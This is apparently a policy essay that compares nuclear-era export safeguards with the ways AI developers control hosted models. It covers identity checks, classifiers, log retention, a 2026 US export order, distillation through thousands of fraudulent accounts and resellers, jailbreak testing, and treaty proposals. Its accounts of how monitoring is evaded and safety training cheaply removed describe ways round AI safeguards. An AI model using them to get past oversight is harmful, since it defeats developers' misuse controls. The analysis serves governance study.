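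India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but the United States would release only the less powerful X-MP/14. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987) records that a minister, K. Natwar Singh, told parliament the smaller model met India's needs. The governments signed an agreement in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* called it the first American sale of such a computer to a non-Western country.

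Outsiders know the security terms for the Cray supercomputer mainly from press accounts. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says that the United States sold the machine under strict conditions and kept it under "direct US security" at a weather centre in New Delhi. The Americans seem to have enforced the terms. According to a press account reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray officials pointed to Indian newspaper complaints that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off the weather service's computer.

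The control in New Delhi was stronger than Canada's control over CIRUS, because someone could turn a user away before the user ran anything. It probably helped that there was one large machine in one place and that few people needed it.

American officials doubted that such a plan would work for a Cray supercomputer that Israel wanted, which scientists would use over a network. The manufacturer argued that a bomb designer would not want to expose data and software on an open network. An official who opposed the sale answered that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The Energy Department eventually supported the Cray and opposed smaller computers for the universities, because scientists secretly working on a bomb would be less likely to be detected on the smaller machines. An AI service has the same difficulty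 on a larger scale, since a developer can know a few approved customers well but not millions of ordinary ones.

India also found substitutes for the guarded Cray, and guarding one computer is less useful once the customer can build or buy another. In 1994 the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore was building a standby for the Cray. According to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994), its designer said it would match the Cray's computing power and cost 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray. By 1996 Cray itself was offering India far more advanced models, because Washington had relaxed its controls. In GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), Congress's auditors criticized the government for relaxing them without working out how countries such as India and Pakistan could use the computers for military purposes.

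### How a developer controls a hosted model

In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane said AI developers must restrict how people use a system and stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The second task is very hard when the software runs on the user's own computer, so Shevlane recommended cloud services. Anthropic's published rules for Claude show how this approach works in 2026.

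Control begins with deciding where to sell. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

Anthropic requires some users to prove their identity with a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them, for example when a user appeals. The check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later.

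Once a customer has access, software screens the requests and answers. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to spot dangerous material, cover certain subjects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The classifiers also looked for distillation attempts. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That could still mean tens of thousands of flags per million sessions, too many for people to read, so in most cases only software can monitor use.

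Screening each request separately does not catch misuse spread over many sessions or accounts. Anthropic therefore logs all traffic to its most capable models and keeps the logs for 30 days by default, so that it can compare requests over time.

Finally, the developer can end access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* tells approved security teams that the usage policy still applies in full and that the company may "review, narrow, or withdraw" their permission. Anthropic could close the account of a user like ChatBIT's creators the same day, whereas Meta could do little more than object to ChatBIT.

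This control is weaker for a ban on military use than for a ban on, say, writing attack software, because the classifiers look for dangerous subjects. An army translating supply forms sends much the same text as a hospital doing so, and the developer could tell them apart only by knowing who the customer is. The guards in New Delhi also relied on knowing who the users were, and probably could not have judged a user's calculations.

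### One model, two sets of permissions

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos and show a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This arrangement began in June, when Mythos went only to a small group of organisations protecting important software and infrastructure. In October Anthropic opened applications more widely, with three levels of access for security teams, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted use of its cyber models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

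Washington made a similar distinction when it offered India the X-MP/14 and withheld the X-MP/24, but it had to decide before delivery. An AI developer can move a customer from Fable to Mythos, or back again, without shipping anything. It can also loosen a rule that proves too strict. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85 per cent because they were stopping harmless work, while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

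Only the safeguards separate the public version from the restricted one, so a user who bypasses them gets some of what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every bypass, or "jailbreak". Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal one, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can detect them first through monitoring.

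### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

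Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If those tests are right, the order did little to limit what attackers could do. But the government had only three days to judge a new model, and a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a mistaken release. The case for acting first would have been stronger if officials had explained it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that they published neither the order nor their reasons.

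The order also extended the law on diversion. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

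On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised designated government agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards. A similar order could not have recalled copies of a model whose developer had already published its weights.

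### Distillation and resold access

Some customers don't need a model's weights if they can collect enough of its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms and its ban on sales to China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly sought |
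|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding and image analysis |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the sixteen million exchanges. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach without attracting attention. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it compared accounts and found many similar requests aimed at the same few skills. Anthropic says it linked the traffic to the three companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

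Anthropic competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports, so it had an interest in publicising them. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its restrictions to collect outputs. The practice was therefore probably widespread. The benefit to the companies is harder to judge, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Anthropic's published figures don't establish its claim that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

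The companies bought their access from resellers, which run large numbers of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. An identity check doesn't help much if the buyer is an intermediary, as Norway found when it sold heavy water to a German trader.

Criminals also use resellers. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The agency said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). An API is the connection through which programs use a hosted model. The agency gave no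 figure for either source, and if most attackers use open models, better policing of hosted ones will do little to stop them. It also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, so resold access seems to have made attacks cheaper and faster without making new kinds possible.

### What a supplier cannot recall

When a developer suspends a customer's account, it blocks only future requests. A customer who has already received a list of flaws in a program still has the list. The customer's staff also keep what they learned, as India's rocket engineers did after their training abroad.

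A model trained on the answers also remains after the developer cuts off access. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign unusually early, while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but it could not take back the millions of answers they had collected. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

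A right of return, like the American claim on plutonium made with American equipment, would be very hard to enforce on a model distilled from Claude's answers, because those answers blend with the rest of the training data. Anthropic is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers, which may be more practical than trying to reclaim a model afterwards. The Chinese military has adopted DeepSeek's models since early 2025, so Claude's abilities could reach an army that Anthropic would not have accepted as a customer, though nobody has publicly traced the whole route.

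### What monitoring costs customers

A developer can detect misuse only by examining what honest customers do too. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that the law often forbids them to share, and many found it difficult to use models whose supplier kept logs. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that individual users worried about what might happen to their identity documents.

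Anthropic's answer is a system it designed with more than 100 corporate customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of serious misuse and sends its warnings directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the logs or the warnings. OpenAI had adopted a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

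Sending misuse warnings to the customer works well for a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but poorly for a peaceful-use assurance, because the customer itself may be breaking the promise. A ministry that had given a model to its army would receive the warning about its own conduct. This resembles Canada's 1960 letter on CIRUS, which left India to inspect itself. Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests, but the part of the system that detects patterns over time would report to the customer. A developer could refuse this option to governments, though they also have secrets to protect.

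Customers also come to depend on the supplier and on the supplier's government. Taiwan gave way to Washington largely because it relied on American protection and fuel. After a US government order in June 2026, customers who had broken no rule lost access to two models for more than two weeks and had no way to prepare. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order had raised concern among developers and customers about further intervention. A foreign government might reasonably prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

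The supplier also decides who gets access to a model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had come closer than other testers to a general bypass of Fable 5, reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that the institute had never before missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. A supplier that can choose its testers can leave out an effective one for any reason, whereas inspectors of a nuclear plant have at least a written right to enter.

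Biologists have had to use a weaker model for legitimate research, especially on viruses and toxins, unless they gained approval. Approval is harder to get for a small laboratory in a poor country, where a researcher may lack the required papers or a registered institution. When Anthropic expanded its programme for defenders of critical software, it added about 150 organisations in a little over fifteen countries, which leaves out most of the world. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites security teams and life scientists to apply directly, and the company offers free access to 10,000 scientists worldwide. But free access to the public model does not help scientists whose subjects the classifiers block.

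Poorer countries have long complained that export controls on biology, meant to prevent weapons, also keep them from peaceful uses. They could fairly say the same about limits on access to AI models. Careful vetting of users would address part of this complaint, but vetting takes staff, and a company has more reason to vet a large bank than a university that pays little.

### A hospital network and a ministry

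Suppose a developer supplies a model to a hospital network and to the health ministry of the same country, and both promise not to use it for military purposes. The hospitals use it to summarise patient records, but the ministry quietly lets the army send it about 1,000 requests a day to sort intelligence reports. The developer finds out after ninety days.

| | Model supplied as a download | Model supplied as a service |
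|---|---|---|
| How the developer finds out | A leak, a news report or a published paper | The same, or its own monitoring |
| What it can do that day | End the ministry's licence and ask it to delete the files | Close the ministry's account |
| What the army still has | A working model | About 90,000 answers, and anything it has built from them |
| Effect on the hospitals | None | None, if the developer can tell the two customers apart |

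If the model was supplied as a download, the army can ignore the demand and keep using the model. If the developer runs it as a service, the developer can cut off the army's access and look for evidence in its logs. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it can examine about 30,000 of the army's requests, but the earlier 60,000 will have been deleted, so it may never learn how the diversion began. If the ministry has chosen to keep the logs itself, the developer may have no more evidence than it would with a download.

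The developer also has to recognise the use as military. If the army had used the model to sort intelligence reports, that would have been fairly clear from the text of its requests. If it had used the model to summarise wounded soldiers' records, its requests would have looked like the hospitals' requests, though the developer might not have objected to that use.

After the developer closes the army's account, the army could turn to a reseller or ask for a hospital's password. A sudden change in that hospital's requests might reveal this. If it does not, the developer has to either tolerate the use or suspend the hospitals as well. The developer's government might instead order it to cut off everyone in the country, as the June order cut off every foreign national, and doctors would then lose the model along with the army.

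A download would have protected the hospitals from that, for the same reason it protects the army. The developer could try giving the hospitals the download and the ministry the service, but the ministry could then ask the hospitals for a copy.

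## Proposals to share AI models in return for pledges

AI developers set their terms customer by customer, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how hard it is for a company to hold a government to those terms. Some authors propose that governments make the agreements instead. A few leading countries would offer AI models, chips or computing power to other countries, which would accept limits and inspection in return, much as Eisenhower proposed for nuclear energy in 1953.

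Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes combining an inspection agency, a treaty on chips and a joint project to train models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* would leave model weights open and put the controls in the chips. None had become an agreement between governments by December 2026.

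| | O'Keefe | Belfield | *The Open-Weight Paradox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What suppliers give | Cheap access to models, help adapting them, computing power, training or cash | Advanced chips, and use of a jointly trained model | Open weights, and subsidised chips for public services in poorer countries |
| What recipients promise | To regulate powerful AI at home and help keep dangerous systems from non-members | To follow common safety and security standards and track their chips | To use chips that report on their own activity |
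| Who checks | Mainly each member government, with an international body and other members checking its work | An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA | Regional authorities and an international agency |

The pledges in these proposals are mostly about safety, not peaceful use. An army that used a shared model to plan its supplies could probably keep nearly all of them.

### Chips for Peace

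Under O'Keefe's proposal, member countries would regulate only AI systems that tests showed could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. To find the developers of such systems, governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing. Experts from an international body would evaluate each country's enforcement. Members would also review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, do. A country that fell short would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and models.

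Expulsion would stop new deliveries, but the chips and weights a country already held would keep working. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave the agreement and keep the shared assets. India kept the CIRUS reactor running for 36 years after Canada withdrew.

Of the benefits on O'Keefe's list, subsidised access to a hosted model is the easiest to withdraw. Recipients may refuse it for that reason, and O'Keefe wants them to take the lead in choosing their benefits. They could use that influence to loosen the controls, as India did in the 1950s. A draft of the IAEA's statute required countries to deposit plutonium and similar material with the agency, which would release as much as it thought they needed for peaceful work. According to Mukherjee's paper on India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha successfully argued that states had an "inalienable right" to hold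 such material themselves.

The plan also assumes that private companies will do most of the advanced AI work and that governments will regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe accepts that governments may be less willing to regulate their own AI projects. But a peaceful-use promise is mainly about what a government itself will do, so the plan is weakest for government projects, where such a promise matters most.

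### Licensed hosts for a shared model

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies jointly fund a large computing centre and train a model there. People in the participating countries could then use the model through a service run by the partnership. Alternatively, the partnership could send the model's weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer access to it.

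Belfield compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors from the International AI Agency would watch the licensed hosts for copying and for further training that gave the model dangerous abilities. The comparison works poorly for copying, because a host that copies a model still has the original. Inspectors would have to watch the host's storage, networks and staff, or rely on protected areas inside chips, which make weights harder to steal.

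Chips would be easier to check. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. The registry could start with reports from just six companies. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Inspectors would also check chips at random.

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and inspectors check 100 of them. If someone has diverted 10,000 chips, about the size of the cluster Belfield associates with GPT-4, the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one missing. If someone has diverted 100, the chance is only about 10 per cent. A hundred chips are far too few to train a leading model, but they could run a copy of one.

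Governments would stop selling advanced chips to a country that broke the rules until it complied again. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date within years or even months. It probably would work on a country that wants to train the best models, but a ministry content with the model it had could keep using it for years.

Belfield also describes a stronger penalty, in which chips would need regularly renewed electronic permission to keep working. This would come close to a right of return, because the supplier could disable equipment it could not retrieve. But the buyer would have to trust a foreign government with that power, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a warning that even allies might avoid such chips.

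### Open weights on governed chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, takes the perspective of countries that would receive shared models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. For most of the others, open weights are one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. The paper argues that if suppliers restrict the weights, users will turn to unsupervised copies, smuggled chips and foreign providers with looser rules.

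The paper has better evidence for this on chips than on weights. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, so smugglers can evade hardware controls. But the paper proposes controlling hardware, and the case doesn't show that restricting weights makes anyone less safe.

Under the paper's scheme, chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size and send regular confirmation of compliance. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copies. Chips on isolated networks, including military ones, would carry licences that expired unless renewed. Inspectors would look more closely if the records did not match the declared work, if reports stopped arriving, or if a credible outsider reported a breach. They would first require the user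 to fix the problem, then suspend its certification, and would refer serious cases to a body that could ask governments to cut off chips and computing power.

Of the three proposals, this one gives the most detail on how inspectors would respond to a breach, but its controls are poorly suited to open weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it on older chips, which lack the new controls and will stay in use for years. Smaller models also run on ordinary consumer computers. An experiment the paper cites found that undoing a model's safety training can cost less than $0.20, so the computing job would be too small to ever trigger a record.

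*The Open-Weight Paradox* includes limits on use among the things inspectors would verify, which brings it closest to a peaceful-use assurance. But a chip can more easily record how much calculation it has done than whether the result helped a hospital or an army.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

All three proposals borrow from nuclear control, and some critics think that is a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI's usefulness also varies by degree, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Most importantly for inspectors, AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, which works only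 if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They would rather build on national and international standards bodies, such as those for aviation and medicines.

Belfield answers that the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear-related dual-use equipment. Each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few firms dominate but expect Chinese companies to catch up. They also point to smuggling and to better methods that let developers do more with less computing power.

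Controls on chips can limit who trains the largest models, at least for a time. They do much less to limit who uses an existing model, and a peaceful-use promise covers how a model is used.

Nuclear material is easier to police than chips, and scarcity is only part of the reason. Plutonium has to leave the civilian stock before it can go into a bomb, so a careful count can reveal the loss. Counting chips would not reveal a change in use, because a chip can switch from processing hospital records to sorting intelligence reports without being moved.

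Hosted access comes closer to filling the gap because the supplier can see how the model is used, but the supplier would do the checking rather than an independent inspector. A foreign ministry would have to let a company in another country examine its work, and many ministries would refuse.

The role of private companies could help or hinder a bargain over AI. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* lists the lack of state control among the reasons why nuclear models may not suit AI, though it still recommends that nuclear experts help adapt their tools. O'Keefe, by contrast, thinks a bargain would work best if private companies led, because governments find it easier to regulate companies than themselves. That condition will become harder to meet as more governments buy or build AI for their own security.

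### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Scholars have used the nuclear comparison for more than designing an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, selected from academic databases, preprints and the web. These works cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

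Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Writers can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what failed, and examples of radical plans that governments once took seriously. One was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. According to one of the works reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could say the same of O'Keefe's and Belfield's proposals, which both depend on an American and allied lead in chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely.

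Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so the sample over-represents writers who already thought the comparison worthwhile. The sample is good evidence of how scholars use nuclear history, but not of whether the lessons they draw are right.

Hatz also co-wrote *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a pair of essays on Eisenhower's programme. The essays argue that governments probably could not strike the same bargain over AI, because nobody has drawn a line for AI like the one between reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, and because it is very hard to verify that an advanced model is safe. Restricting chips could also deepen the division between rival blocs.

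The essays suggest "if-then commitments" as an alternative. Developers could continue their work unless tests found a dangerous ability agreed on in advance. Inspectors would check test results instead of counting chips. Like the classifiers on hosted models, this approach is better suited to a narrow danger, such as help with making a pathogen, than to military use in general. The tests would also determine only when a developer should stop, so governments would still need a way to make it stop.

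Another candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this measure to halt dangerous training runs, not to share models, but a sharing agreement could use it too. Regulators would step in when a run passed a set number of calculations, such as 10<sup>25</sup>. The number is objective, but any fixed limit goes out of date as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. The paper proposes that experts regularly revise the limit using tests of what models can do. Measuring training would still not show how someone used the finished model.

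### What governments have adopted

As of December 2026, no international agency could inspect how a country used a shared AI model. The United States had adopted parts of the idea of exchanging access for pledges in its export rules. Since 2007, a US programme has let approved organisations in certain countries, at first China, receive some dual-use goods without a separate licence for each, provided they accept monitoring and make commitments about use.

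In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule extended the programme's approach to data centres around the world and capped the computing power that companies could build up in each country. The government withdrew the rule that May, before anyone could learn much from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some system of country tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with countries that had not sided with either Washington or Beijing. That August Washington agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, without requiring a new promise from the buyers.

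Conditions could also be attached to data centres in the Gulf. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, recommended that the United States keep developing them with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards. But the safeguards were meant to keep the two countries from overtaking America in computing power, so a recipient could comply with them and still use every chip for its army.

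*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States announced new initiatives for Pax Silica, its AI consortium with other countries, and that an under secretary of state promoted a shared international commitment on AI. At about the same time, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to unnamed sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Under Atoms for Peace, countries had to promise not to use American technology for military purposes, whereas national security was a reason for proposing to share these models.
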